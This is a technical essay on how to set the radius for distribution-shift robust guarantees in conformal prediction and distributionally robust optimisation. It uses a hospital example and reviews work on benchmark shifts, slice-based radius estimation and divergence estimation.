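In *A Unified Perspective* (August 2026), Long and colleagues calibrated a classifier on 1,000 clean images and tested it on corrupted versions of the other 49,000, with a target coverage of 90%. They repeated this 200 times for Gaussian noise, motion blur and fog. Under Gaussian noise, the coverage of ordinary conformal sets fell from 87% at severity 1 to 50% at severity 5.

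Severity is a setting of the corruption program, not a distance. The drop at severity 1 implies a chi-squared divergence of at least 0.005 between the clean and corrupted scores, and the drop at severity 5 implies at least 0.889, a lower limit more than a hundred times as large. The allowance needed for shift also differs between corruptions at the same severity. At severity 2, it was smaller for fog than for either noise or blur.

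Long and colleagues then tested methods with a fixed allowance for shift. For the Lévy-Prokhorov methods, they used a local radius of 0.002 and a global radius of 0.020. They chose these values so that one of the methods would reach 90% average coverage at severity 1. Choosing them this way already required labelled results on corrupted images.

On mild blur (severity 1), that method covered 90.7% of images, with a median of 2.5 labels per set. A stricter version is designed to reach 90% coverage for at least nine in ten calibration sets, not just on average. It met this goal at severities 1 and 2 for all three corruptions, though its sets for mild blur had a median of 6.8 labels. At higher severities it fell short. At severity 5, the variant that declined most slowly met the goal in about 40% of trials, often by returning all 1,000 labels.

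A larger radius might not have helped. Under total variation, the drop at severity 5 corresponds to a radius of at least 0.40, far above the 0.1 at which a 90% guarantee becomes trivial. A chi-squared radius of 0.889 would keep the threshold finite, at the 0.995 quantile, but 0.889 is also only a lower bound on the shift.

The experiment shows how a guarantee fails once a shift exceeds the guarantee's radius, but not how severely a deployed camera's images will be corrupted. It also cannot show whether those images will be noisy, foggy or different in some way that ImageNet-C does not include.

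Taori and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including 38 kinds of image corruption and seven natural shifts. They found that robustness to synthetic changes at most weakly predicted robustness to natural ones. The study covers only image classification and measures accuracy rather than coverage, but it is evidence against expecting a radius set on ImageNet-C to hold for new photographs.

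### Measuring the distance directly

The alternative is to ignore accuracy and measure how far apart the source and target data are. This requires choosing a distance, and some common choices miss shifts that matter.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, separate two kinds of shift. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two datasets, such as cartoon outlines in a dataset otherwise made up of photographs. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both datasets but go with different labels, such as a green pasture that usually means "cow" in one dataset and "camel" in the other. Let p(z) and q(z) be the densities of a feature z in the source and target data. Their definitions are

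diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features found in only one dataset,

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over features found in both,

where the sum runs over the labels y. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1.

To estimate them, Ye and colleagues train a neural network to guess which dataset an example came from, given its image and label. They take eight numbers from inside the network as features, estimate the density of those features in each dataset, and compute the two integrals.

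They compared this method with standard distances on Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits in which colour is linked to the class of digit. They kept the link fixed in the training data and varied it in the test data. Between the test data with the same link and the test data where it differed most, the Wasserstein distance rose from 0.06 to 0.08, and the maximum mean discrepancy, another standard measure, rose only from 0.00 to 0.01. The estimated correlation shift rose from 0.00 to 0.67.

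A simplified version shows how a distance can miss such a change. Suppose two classes are equally common, and 10% of the first and 90% of the second are red in training, but these shares are reversed in use. Half of all digits are red in both cases, so any distance computed from colour alone is zero, while the chi-squared divergence for colour and label together is 3.56. The accuracy of a classifier that relies on colour falls from 90% to 10%.

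This matters for real data because the shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 appears to be almost entirely of this kind. The next table gives some of Ye and colleagues' estimates, each averaged over five runs and shown with its standard error.

| Dataset | What differs | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17-WILDS | Hospital | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 |
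| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and digit | 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| ImageNetV2 | New images, same procedure | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |
| ImageNet-A | Images that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.05 |

None of these numbers can be used as a radius. The estimate for Camelyon17-WILDS is above the theoretical maximum of 1, and its standard error is almost as large as the estimate. ImageNetV2 has only ten images per class, which is very few for estimating densities in eight dimensions. The method returned 0.00 for data without a shift, so the 0.49 is probably not all noise, but its error could be large. Using samples to get a reliable upper bound on a divergence is even harder than estimating the divergence.

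The estimated shift also depends on the network and how long it is trained. With a different network, one run on PACS gave a diversity shift of 2.68. On Colored MNIST, EfficientNet-b0 gave correlation shifts between 0.16 and 0.77 across five splits after short training, and between 0.82 and 0.98 after training eight times as long. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between several other networks, and they expect the estimates to converge as networks become large enough. A user who has to state a radius today still needs to know whether a given network is large enough and has trained for long enough, and has no true value to check the estimate against.

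Diversity shift can also be too high for any finite KL or chi-squared radius to cover. It is the average of the share of source data and the share of target data whose features do not occur in the other dataset. If it is 0.81, as for PACS, then at least 62% of the target data have features that never occur in the source, so the KL and chi-squared divergences of the target features from the source features are infinite.

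Nobody can tell from a sample whether a feature is impossible or just very rare. Ye and colleagues treat an estimated density below 10⁻¹² as zero, so a slightly different cutoff could turn an infinite divergence into an extremely large finite one. The divergence between scores may still be moderate, but checking this requires labelled target data.

The two measures also leave out shifts that change only the proportions of groups. In the hospital example, both age groups occur in both years, and within each group the diagnoses are as common as before. With age group as the feature, the diversity shift and the correlation shift are therefore both zero, but coverage still fell because the proportions of the two groups changed.

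This could help explain the small values for ImageNet-A, which contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. That network's accuracy on ImageNet-A is therefore zero. If it classifies 76% of ordinary images correctly, as a ResNet-50 does on ImageNet, the total variation between the two datasets must be at least 0.76, but the estimates in the table are 0.02 and 0.06. Either most of the difference is in how often shared features occur, which the two definitions do not count, or the network trained to estimate the shift failed to detect it.

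Ye and colleagues warn that the size of a shift on their scales does not indicate how hard it is for a model. With standard training, a classifier reached 94.7% accuracy on Camelyon17-WILDS and 42.6% on Terra Incognita, although the estimated diversity shifts were similar. The tasks have two and ten classes, so the accuracies are not directly comparable, but the gap is too large to infer the harm to a model from the estimated shift. The measures are intended to help researchers choose training algorithms rather than set a radius.

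### How the choice of data affects the radius

Benchmark designers want datasets that separate good models from bad ones. A shift that doesn't affect any model's performance is of little use to them, so they tend to look for shifts that cause failures. As a result, benchmark shifts are unrepresentative of those that ordinary users meet.

The clearest case is ImageNet-A, which contains labelled images downloaded from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, excluding those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. Given 76% accuracy on ordinary images, the chi-squared divergence for that network is at least 0.76 / (2 × 0.24) = 1.58. This bound follows from the filter and would be the same whether hard images made up half of the downloaded collection or one in a thousand.

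The filter affects other models differently. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy rose steeply among more accurate models. A developer whose model resembles the ResNet-50 would therefore infer a much larger radius than a developer with a stronger model.

Some of the natural shifts in the same study depend even more directly on the model. For two sets of video clips, Taori and colleagues scored each model on its worst frame among several nearly identical ones. The worst frame can differ between models, so there is no single target distribution whose distance could be measured. A robust guarantee, however, has to hold for a particular deployment distribution that does not depend on the model.

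Selection can also make shifts look too small. Taori and colleagues used only natural test sets whose images and labels people had carefully reviewed, and only classes that matched ImageNet's. Both restrictions make sense for comparing accuracies, but a hospital's new data may include diseases absent last year and records that doctors mislabelled. Recollected test sets leave out even more, because their makers try to reproduce the original conditions. The values of 0.052 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.056 for ImageNetV2 come from such test sets, so they are poor guides to the shift in a year when the hospital changes its admission software.

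### Many benchmarks as a reference class

One reply to these objections is that no single benchmark has to match the hospital's shift. On this view, the hospital could treat many benchmarks as a reference class, a collection of similar cases from which to judge a new one, and choose a radius larger than most of the shifts in it. Insurers similarly set premiums from a record of past storms without knowing next year's.

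Suppose the hospital knows the sizes of K past shifts, and the coming shift is exchangeable with them. By the rank argument behind conformal prediction, the coming shift is no larger than the largest past shift with probability at least K/(K + 1). With 19 past shifts, that probability is at least 95%.

This guarantee is weaker than the original, because the shift may now exceed the radius. If the lists cover at least 90% of patients whenever the shift is inside the radius, overall coverage is at least 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. To guarantee 0.90 overall, the hospital would have to aim for about 0.947 coverage inside the radius. These figures are averages over possible shifts as well as patients, so coverage could be much lower in an unlucky year.

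The argument requires the same measure of shift in every case. For the hospital, each shift must be measured as the distance between score distributions, using the hospital's own classifier and the same divergence throughout. A shift size measured on animal photographs does not meet this requirement. The sizes must also be actual distances or upper limits on them. A drop in coverage gives only a lower limit, and the largest of 19 lower limits can be smaller than a typical shift.

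If one of the 19 past shifts has an infinite distance, the largest value is useless as a radius. The hospital could instead use the 18th smallest value, which the coming shift exceeds with a probability of at most 10%. If two of the distances are infinite, the 18th smallest is infinite as well, so it can't be used either.

Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet. It would hold if researchers drew the benchmark shifts at random from a list of all past and future deployments, but no such list exists. Instead, they pick datasets that are available, labeled and difficult, and several datasets often share an origin. Of the seven natural shifts that Taori and colleagues studied, four came from the same two collections of videos. Even if all seven were exchangeable, they would support a confidence of only 87.5%.

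The nine reweighted regression datasets of Cauchois and colleagues form a small reference class of this sort. The radius of 0.01 in those tests was roughly the median chi-squared divergence over all datasets and amounts of reweighting, so about half of the shifts fell outside it. The median also depends on which amounts of reweighting were tested. Leaving out the weakest would have raised it, even though the shifts that occur in practice would be the same.

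A narrower class might be more defensible. A hospital with ten years of labelled records that its classifier never trained on could measure nine year-to-year changes, all with the same scores. If the tenth change were exchangeable with those nine, it would be no larger than the largest of them with probability 90%. But hospitals merge, populations age and doctors revise disease definitions, so the changes may grow over time. The class also has no counterpart to the first year with a new virus or records system.

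Long and colleagues list the choice of radius as an open problem in their 2026 paper. Every method they compared needs the size of the shift as an input. They ask for a method that estimates this size from data and accounts for the estimation error in the final guarantee.

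## Setting the radius from the calibration data alone

Before deployment, the hospital's only labelled data are last year's records. Several published rules turn data like these into a radius, but most produce a sampling radius, which does not account for shift. A smaller group of methods uses variation within the records as a guide to how far future data may move.

### Radii that shrink as the sample grows

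Suppose the hospital sorts n patients into K categories, such as age groups. Let pᵢ be the true share of category i and p̂ᵢ its share in the sample. The chi-squared divergence of the sample from the truth is

½ Σ (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ.

Multiplying it by 2n gives Pearson's statistic, which statisticians use to test whether data fit a given distribution. In large samples, this statistic approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The KL divergence times 2n has the same limit, whichever of the two distributions comes first. A ball around the sample therefore contains the true distribution with probability about 95% if its radius is the 95th percentile of that chi-squared distribution, divided by 2n.

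With two age groups, the percentile is 3.84, so 999 records give a radius of 0.0019. The hospital's change in age mix had a divergence of 0.281, about 146 times as large. With a hundred times as many records, the radius would fall to 0.00002, but the divergence would still be 0.281.

The limit is an approximation for large samples. Balsubramani (2026), in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*, proves a bound from which a radius follows for every sample size. With probability at least 95%, the KL divergence of the sample from its source is at most

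(K log(n + 1) + log 20) / n.

For ten categories and 999 records, this is 0.072, more than eight times the approximate value of 0.0085. It also falls towards zero as n grows.

Neither rule works directly for continuous data, because a KL or chi-squared ball around a finite sample contains only distributions on the values already observed. Wasserstein balls also include distributions on unobserved values. They are common in distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model or picks a decision to minimise the worst expected loss in a ball. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules for setting the radius in DRO. A standard result, which Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved in 2018, uses a radius of order n^(−1/d) for n records with d dimensions, where d is greater than 2. With ten dimensions, halving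 the radius requires 1,024 times as many records.

Later researchers looked for ways to make the radius shrink faster. For linear models, a radius of order 1/√n is enough. The same rate is possible if the ball only has to contain some distribution with the same best model as the true one. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, assume that known equations link the variables and let only the noise terms vary. They report that the radius then shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the number of dimensions.

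Shrinking the radius faster is an improvement if sampling error is the only concern, but it removes protection sooner for a hospital worried that next year's patients will differ. Li and colleagues conclude that a vanishing radius makes DRO a tool against overfitting to noise in a particular sample, not a method for handling sizable shifts.

### Why cross-validation favours a small radius

In cross-validation, a developer holds back part of the data, fits the model on the rest with each candidate radius, and keeps the radius that does best on the held-back part. The split is random, so there is no shift between the two parts. For the hospital's lists, the ordinary threshold covers about 90% of held-back patients, and a larger radius only makes the lists longer. A developer who used cross-validation to find the shortest lists that reach the target would therefore choose a radius near zero.

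In *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*, Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019) measured how small the best-validating radius can be. They trained a robust logistic regression on 20 labelled examples from a breast cancer dataset and varied the Wasserstein radius. The radius with the best test performance was about 1% of the distance between the 20 examples and the test distribution. The test data came from the same population as the examples, so this radius was too small even to cover sampling error.

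A small radius also helps because it acts as regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model from relying too heavily on a few examples. As the radius grows, performance improves and then declines, and it peaks at a radius much smaller than the ball would need to contain the true distribution.

Such a radius also gives little protection against larger shifts. Frogner and colleagues trained classifiers to be robust up to one radius, then looked for the worst distribution slightly further away. They found that the training had given little robustness beyond that radius.

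When the radius was large enough to contain the true distribution, the classifier gave both classes a probability of 0.5 for every input on all but one of the datasets, and its guarantee was no better than random guessing. This remained true with up to 1,000 labelled examples.

Frogner and colleagues made the large radius usable by removing unrealistic distributions from the ball. They kept only those whose inputs matched a large set of unlabelled examples and whose label proportions fell within stated limits. On every dataset, this produced informative classifiers and guarantees at sample sizes where the full ball produced neither. It also allowed them to choose the radius differently, by taking the largest one at which the classifier was still reasonably confident. Requiring a median confidence of 0.7 on the unlabelled data often gave a ball that contained the true distribution.

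That rule finds the most robustness a model can provide, so it would give the hospital the same radius whether next year's patients change greatly or not at all. Matching the unlabelled examples is also safe only if they come from the distribution on which the model will be used.

### What a wrong radius costs

Li and colleagues, writing in August 2026, study how well a DRO decision performs on one particular deployment distribution, at Wasserstein distance D from the source. Let L be the most that the loss can change when a record moves by one unit. Their upper bound on the excess loss, compared with the best decision for the deployment distribution, has two terms that depend on the radius r:

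- L times the distance from the edge of the ball to the deployment distribution, which is L(D − r) until r reaches D and zero afterwards.
- The largest rise in expected loss that a shift within the ball can cause for the best source decision. It starts at zero and grows with r.

The second term grows by at most L per unit of radius, so the sum cannot rise before r reaches D or fall afterwards. The bound is therefore lowest at r = D, the unknown distance. Apart from sampling error, the bound can be worse than that of ordinary training only if the radius is too large.

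Robust satisficing, an alternative to DRO, needs no radius. The user states an acceptable expected loss τ, and the method picks the decision for which losses above τ grow most slowly as the data move away from the sample. Formally, it finds the smallest k for which

expected loss under P ≤ τ + k × (distance from P to the sample)

holds for every distribution P. The guarantee covers all distributions but weakens with distance. In the corresponding bound on excess loss, the two terms are kD and the amount by which τ exceeds the lowest loss achievable on the sample. The slope k is never greater than L.

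Which method has the better bound depends on what the user knows about the shift. If the size D is known and the direction is not, a ball of radius D removes the first term completely, while satisficing still has kD. Suppose instead that the direction is known and the user has to guess the size. With a guess of r, the first term is L(D − r) for the ball and kD for satisficing, so satisficing does better on it when

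r / D ≤ 1 − k / L.

If k is half of L, the guess must be no more than half the true size. Satisficing also does at least as well on the second term, apart from sampling error, so its bound is the lower of the two in this case. If the guess is correct or too high, either method can do better.

Simulations broadly supported this. In one, a shop ordered two products before knowing demand. Each unsold unit cost 1, and each missing unit cost 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. For this loss, an unrestricted Wasserstein ball would give the same order as ordinary training, so Li and colleagues limited the ball to normal distributions with different means. Across shifts of known size in 500 random directions, DRO generally had lower losses than satisficing, which was worse overall than ordinary training.

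They then fixed the true shift at 16 units, made its direction known, and tried guesses of its size from one-third to four times the true value. Satisficing could beat DRO when the guess was far too low and demand rose mainly for the second product, but its losses climbed quickly as the guess increased when demand rose mainly for the first.

In a second simulation, ten stores could stock up in advance or pay 30 per unit for emergency orders. Satisficing was cheaper than DRO when the guessed rise in demand was far below the true rise. When the guess was too high and advance stock cost only 5 per unit, DRO ordered so much that it cost substantially more than satisficing or ordinary training.

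Satisficing requires choosing τ instead of the radius, and Li and colleagues also set τ from the guessed shift. They note that there is no principled way to choose either number from the training data alone.

### Slices as stand-ins for the future

Cauchois and colleagues search the calibration data for groups on which the model does badly. If the hospital's lists cover 90% of patients in each of several groups, they also cover 90% under any mixture of those groups, provided that nothing changes within each group. Their procedure makes the lists long enough for the worst large group and then calculates the radius that corresponds to that length.

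The groups are slices of the input space. A direction v assigns a weight to each feature, and a slice contains the patients whose weighted sum v·x lies between two limits. If all the weight is on age, the slices are age ranges. A setting δ gives the smallest fraction of the data that a slice may hold. Cauchois and colleagues call the first version of the procedure Algorithm 1. It has four steps:

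1. Draw k directions at random from a distribution that the user chooses.
2. For a candidate threshold, find the slice with the lowest coverage along each direction, among slices that hold at least δ of the data.
3. Take the lowest threshold at which the worst slice reaches 1 − α in nearly all directions. The user sets the share of directions that may fail.
4. Let β be the fraction of calibration scores at or below that threshold. For the chi-squared divergence, the radius is (β − (1 − α))² / (2β(1 − β)).

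The last step reverses the worst-case quantile calculation to find the radius. In the hospital example, older patients make up a fifth of the records, and the ordinary threshold covers only 70% of them. Suppose covering 90% of them requires the 0.97 quantile of all scores. The radius is then 0.07² / (2 × 0.97 × 0.03) = 0.084. The resulting guarantee holds for any shift in the scores up to that size, including shifts caused by changes in Y given X, even though every slice changes only the distribution of X.

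The choice of δ puts a ceiling on the answer. If a slice with a fraction δ of the patients has a miss rate of α, the lists miss at least δα of all patients, so β cannot exceed 1 − δα. Putting this into the formula in step 4 gives

ρ ≤ α(1 − δ)² / (2δ(1 − δα)),

apart from rounding in a finite sample.

| Smallest slice δ | Highest possible level, 90% target | Highest possible radius, 90% target | Highest possible radius, 95% target |
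|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.967 | 0.069 | 0.034 |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 0.163 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.409 | 0.204 |
| 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.907 | 0.452 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 4.905 | 2.451 |

For a 90% target, choosing δ = 1/3 rules out any radius above 0.069 before the user looks at any records. Instead of choosing a distance directly, the user judges how small a group of today's patients could make up all of next year's. Hospital staff may find that easier to judge, but they cannot determine it from the calibration data.

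### Finding the worst direction

Random directions can miss the worst one, especially when there are many features, and an exact search over all directions usually takes too much computation. Algorithm 2 instead uses a single direction. It splits the calibration data in two and fits a linear regression on the first part to predict the score from the features. The coefficients give a direction in which scores tend to rise. The algorithm then finds the worst slice along that direction in the second part and converts the threshold to a radius as before.

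For Algorithm 1, Cauchois and colleagues prove that with enough data and enough random directions, coverage comes close to 1 − α on every sufficiently large slice in nearly all directions. The error in coverage is at most a constant times

√((V log n + t) / (δn)),

where V measures how rich the family of slices is and grows with the number of features, and the result holds with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ. They do not give the constant. If it were 1, then V = 10, t = 3, δ = 0.2 and 999 records would give an error of 0.6, which is far too large for the bound to be informative. A companion result limits overshooting when the scores have a continuous distribution. In roughly the share of directions that may fail, coverage of the worst slice is at most slightly above the target.

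The result for Algorithm 2 is stronger but needs more assumptions. As the sample grows, coverage reaches the target on every large slice in every direction, where a slice now contains all cases beyond a single cut-off. The result assumes that one direction is worst for every threshold. Scores must tend to increase along that direction, and no slice of at least the same size in another direction may have higher scores.

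The algorithm must also find that direction. Cauchois and colleagues show that least-squares regression finds it if the inputs are distributed the same way in all directions after a linear rescaling and some milder conditions hold. For example, a regression with normally distributed inputs and noise that grows along one direction meets these requirements.

They call the assumption of a single worst direction strong, and it can easily fail. If newborns and very old patients are both hard to diagnose, scores fall and then rise with age, so the regression line may be nearly flat. Algorithm 1 can still find either group if one of its random directions puts enough weight on age.

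Both theorems apply only to slices of last year's distribution. To use the resulting radius as a shift radius, the hospital has to assume that next year's distribution will differ from last year's by no more than last year's varied across slices.

### How the slice method performed

The first test used simulated data with ten features, 5,000 calibration examples and 5,000 test examples. Cauchois and colleagues set the coverage target at 95% and δ at 1/3, drew 5,000 random directions, and moved the mean of the test inputs by two standard deviations along one axis. They repeated this with models that ranged from correct to completely wrong. Ordinary conformal prediction lost a lot of coverage as the model got worse, while the robust intervals maintained coverage over a fairly wide range.

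The estimated radius must have been smaller than the shift in the inputs. With these settings it cannot exceed 0.034, while the chi-squared divergence between the old and new inputs is (e⁴ − 1)/2, or 26.8. Coverage held either because only part of the shift affected the scores, or because the resulting change in the scores was milder than the worst case.

In the second test, on the nine reweighted regression datasets, Cauchois and colleagues fixed the radius at 0.01 instead of estimating it. They trained random forests on 50 random splits of each dataset and tried 13 settings of the reweighting. Since 0.01 was roughly the median divergence that these settings produced, they chose the radius with knowledge of the shifts they would test.

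The five datasets where the method clearly helped had divergences from 0.02 to 3.65. With a radius of 0.01 and a 95% target, the formula guarantees only 92% coverage for a divergence of 0.05 and 53% for 3.65. The good results are therefore not evidence that the radius was right. The divergences may also be off by a factor of two, because the paper is inconsistent about the factor 1/2.

Only the third test applied estimated radii to shifts that the researchers had not created. They trained a ResNet-50 on 70% of the original CIFAR-10, MNIST or ImageNet data, calibrated on the other 30%, and tested on recollected images. They repeated this over 20 random splits. The new MNIST images came from QMNIST50K, an extension with 50,000 digits. The target coverage was 95% for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 90% for ImageNet.

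The researchers compared three ways of choosing the direction: random sampling, regression, and a classifier that separates the higher half of the scores from the lower half. All three consistently gave more coverage than ordinary conformal prediction, and the sets were not much larger. They plot the robust coverage without stating the values. They found the agreement among the three versions notable because the structure each assumes probably has little to do with how the new images came about.

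This is encouraging, but all three test sets were attempts to reproduce the original data. Even for shifts of this kind, the result depends on δ. The coverage drop on CIFAR-10.1 implies a divergence of at least 0.052. With a 95% target, the procedure can return a radius that large only if δ is about 0.26 or less. A user who chose δ = 1/3 might still have reached 95% coverage, but without a guarantee.

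### How accurate the estimate has to be

Judging by the formulas for the chi-squared method, moderate errors in ρ are tolerable, although Aolaritei and colleagues object that the method's coverage is very sensitive to ρ. Suppose the true shift is 0.1 and the target coverage is 90%. A hospital that estimates 0.05 uses the 0.961 quantile and has coverage of at least 87.5%. One that estimates 0.2 uses the 0.983 quantile and has coverage of at least 92.4%.

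But estimates from slices can be off by much more than a factor of two. Lowering δ from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the ceiling for a 90% target from 0.163 to 0.907.

Aolaritei and colleagues set their two Lévy-Prokhorov radii using the known amount of corruption they had added and, for iWildCam, labelled test images, rather than calibration data. These radii are easier to interpret than a chi-squared divergence, but last year's records contain neither next year's share of wrong labels nor its amount of noise.

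Slices cannot provide the local radius either, because a slice only reweights existing records and cannot add new values. If a new thermometer reads half a degree too high, no choice of direction or δ will make last year's data show that error.

### Past periods and several environments

The hospital can use groups that arose naturally, such as calendar years or sites, instead of searching for slices. Cauchois and colleagues mention time as a direction that may deserve special attention. Suppose the hospital has ten years of records, with the same number in each year, and uses the date as the only direction with δ = 0.1. The slices then include every year, and the procedure finds the threshold that covers 90% of patients in the worst stretch of at least a year. If that threshold is the 0.94 quantile of the pooled scores, the radius is 0.04² / (2 × 0.94 × 0.06) = 0.014.

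Part of such a radius is noise. With 1,000 records a year, each year's measured coverage has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the worst of ten identical years will typically look about 1.5 points worse than the average. Even if nothing had changed in a decade, comparing the ten calendar years would give a radius of about 0.001, and trying every twelve-month period would give a somewhat larger one.

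The choice of groups can matter more than noise. In the driving data that Long and colleagues studied, grouping by city would have hidden the much larger difference between manoeuvres. A developer with several environments has to know which differences between them affect the model. Even then, the next environment may differ in another way.

A steady trend breaks the assumption that the future stays within past variation. Suppose the share of older patients rises by two percentage points a year, from 20% in the first year to 38% in the tenth. The pooled share is 29%, and the first and last years are the furthest from it, each with a chi-squared divergence of 0.020. If the same trend continues, next year's share will be 40%, with a divergence of 0.029, so a radius set to the largest past deviation will be too small by a third.

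One remedy is to extrapolate from past drift. Li and colleagues analyze shifts with a known direction, assuming a family of distributions that move steadily away from the source as a parameter t increases. If t is time, the family can be fitted to past years as a model of drift. For a normal distribution whose mean moves at constant speed while its spread stays the same, the Wasserstein distance from today is the speed times the time elapsed. If the mean has moved by 0.1 a year, the radius for a model that will run for two years is 0.2. The user then assumes that the speed and direction stay the same, rather than that the data stay within their old range.

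Rahaman and colleagues (2026) also model how conditions affect the data, in their case for robot navigation. They use the model to generate synthetic calibration data, so the radius has to cover only the generator's errors. Errors measured in past environments can set the radius only if the generator is at least as accurate in the next environment. Traffic heavier than any in its training data could make it less accurate just when the vehicle needs a wider margin.

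## Estimating the radius from deployment data

Once the hospital starts using its lists, it can compare new patients' records with last year's. Admission records arrive at once but without a confirmed diagnosis. After a few weeks, doctors may have confirmed several hundred diagnoses, and more arrive while the lists stay in use. Without these labels, the hospital can discover that its patients have changed a lot, but it cannot rule out a large change that it has missed. A few hundred labels help much more, mainly because they let the hospital replace its old threshold.

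### Comparing unlabelled records

A common way to estimate a shift is to train a second classifier to predict whether a record is from last year or this year, using equal numbers of each. If it gives record x a probability p(x) of being new, p(x)/(1 − p(x)) is an estimate of the likelihood ratio. In the age example, a perfect classifier gives a patient of 65 or older a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.714, so the ratio is 2.5. The average of (ratio − 1)²/2 over last year's records estimates the chi-squared divergence.

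*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) uses such ratios as weights w on the calibration records and reports an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². After the age shift, 999 records are equivalent to about 639 equally weighted ones. In large samples the effective size is n/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the chi-squared divergence that the weights imply, so a sharp drop in effective size corresponds to a large estimated radius.

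The classifier's error rate also gives a lower bound on total variation (TV). The lowest error rate any classifier can reach on this task is (1 − TV)/2, or 35% for the age shift, so 1 − 2 × (the classifier's error rate) is at most TV. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that the shortfall is exactly twice the classifier's excess error, which nobody can measure without knowing the best classifier. For example, a classifier that sees only the patient's sex would be right half the time and give an estimate of zero, although the TV for the age shift is 0.3.

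The lower limit itself can be rigorous. Suppose the age classifier errs on 35% of 2,000 held-out records, half from each year. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, its true error rate is at most 0.377 with 95% confidence, so TV is at least 0.245. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) constructs limits of this kind from any single number computed for each record, such as a classifier's output.

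Chi-squared divergence behaves the same way. For any function g of the record,

ρ* ≥ (average of g this year) − (average of g + g²/2 last year),

with equality when g is the true likelihood ratio minus 1. A poor estimate of the ratio makes the right-hand side too small. Better classifiers and more records raise these lower limits, but they never turn them into upper ones.

### Two shifts that samples fail to reveal

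Suppose last year's inputs were spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. Divide the interval into k tiny cells of equal width, pick half of them at random, and let this year's inputs be spread evenly over the chosen half. The likelihood ratio is 2 in the chosen cells and 0 in the others, so TV and the chi-squared divergence are both 1/2.

Even someone who knows last year's distribution exactly can detect the change from m of this year's inputs only if two of them land in the same cell. Otherwise, their cells look like m different cells picked at random from all k, just as they would without a shift. The probability that any two inputs share a cell is at most m(m − 1)/k, which is below 0.001 for 1,000 inputs and a billion cells.

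A method that guarantees an upper limit on TV with 95% confidence therefore has to return at least 0.5 about 95% of the time when nothing has changed, because it can't distinguish that case from the shifted one. The true value can also be higher than 0.5. If this year's inputs occupy only 1% of the cells, TV is 0.99 and the chi-squared divergence is 49.5, but with enough cells the samples still look unchanged.

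An admission record with just 30 yes-or-no entries has about a billion possible values, so a billion cells is a realistic number. Real patients may not shift like this, however, since similar patients tend to become more or less common together. If the hospital assumes that the likelihood ratio is constant within each of 20 broad patient groups, it only has to estimate 20 proportions, and it can put an upper limit on the divergence as long as none of the groups was too rare last year. The limit then depends on that assumption, which a classifier can refute by finding a shift within a group but cannot confirm by finding none.

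The other construction uses a rare event. Suppose one patient in 20,000 this year has a diagnostic code that had probability ε under last year's distribution. A sample of 1,000 new records misses the code with probability 0.95. The code adds about 0.00005 × log(0.00005/ε) to the KL divergence and 0.00005²/(2ε) to the chi-squared divergence. Both terms grow without limit as ε approaches zero, but the chi-squared term grows much faster. At ε = 10⁻¹², the code adds 0.0009 to KL and 1,250 to chi-squared.

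If nothing else changes, this code can lower coverage by at most 0.00005. With a radius large enough to allow for every such event, the hospital would have to list every diagnosis to guard against a very small loss of coverage.

### What it takes to estimate a divergence

The formal results on KL agree with the rare-event example. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) proves that, with two or more categories, every KL estimator has infinite worst-case mean squared error, whatever the sample sizes. Intuitively, the probabilities of the observed samples change continuously with the two distributions, but KL jumps when a probability reaches zero.

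Estimation becomes possible if the likelihood ratio has a known upper limit u. With S categories, the worst-case error goes to zero if and only if the deployment sample is much larger than S/ln S and the calibration sample is much larger than uS/ln S. For 10,000 categories and u = 10, these thresholds are about 1,090 and 10,900, ignoring unknown constants. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) also limits the likelihood ratio. For continuous data, *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* (2020) shows that a method using nearest-neighbour distances converges at nearly the best possible rate, again under assumptions about the two densities.

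If no kind of case becomes more than u times as common in deployment, the chi-squared divergence is at most (u − 1)/2 and the KL divergence is at most log u, so knowing u is enough to set a radius. For u = 10, these limits are 4.5 and 2.3. Deployment data can only tighten a limit obtained from another source.

In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) consider a system that, under covariate shift, has to answer at least a stated share of new queries while keeping the share of wrong answers below a limit. They prove that if the user knows only an upper limit on the ratio, no procedure can match the performance possible with the exact ratios, however much data it has. The half-cells example, where the ratio never exceeds 2, suggests why.

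Assuming that the ratio is constant within strata fixed in advance restores the guarantee. In 1,024 simulated settings, the version with exact ratios issued a certificate in 583, and the version that estimated them did so in 8. Neither issued a false certificate. A robust method that used only the limit on the ratio issued no certificates.

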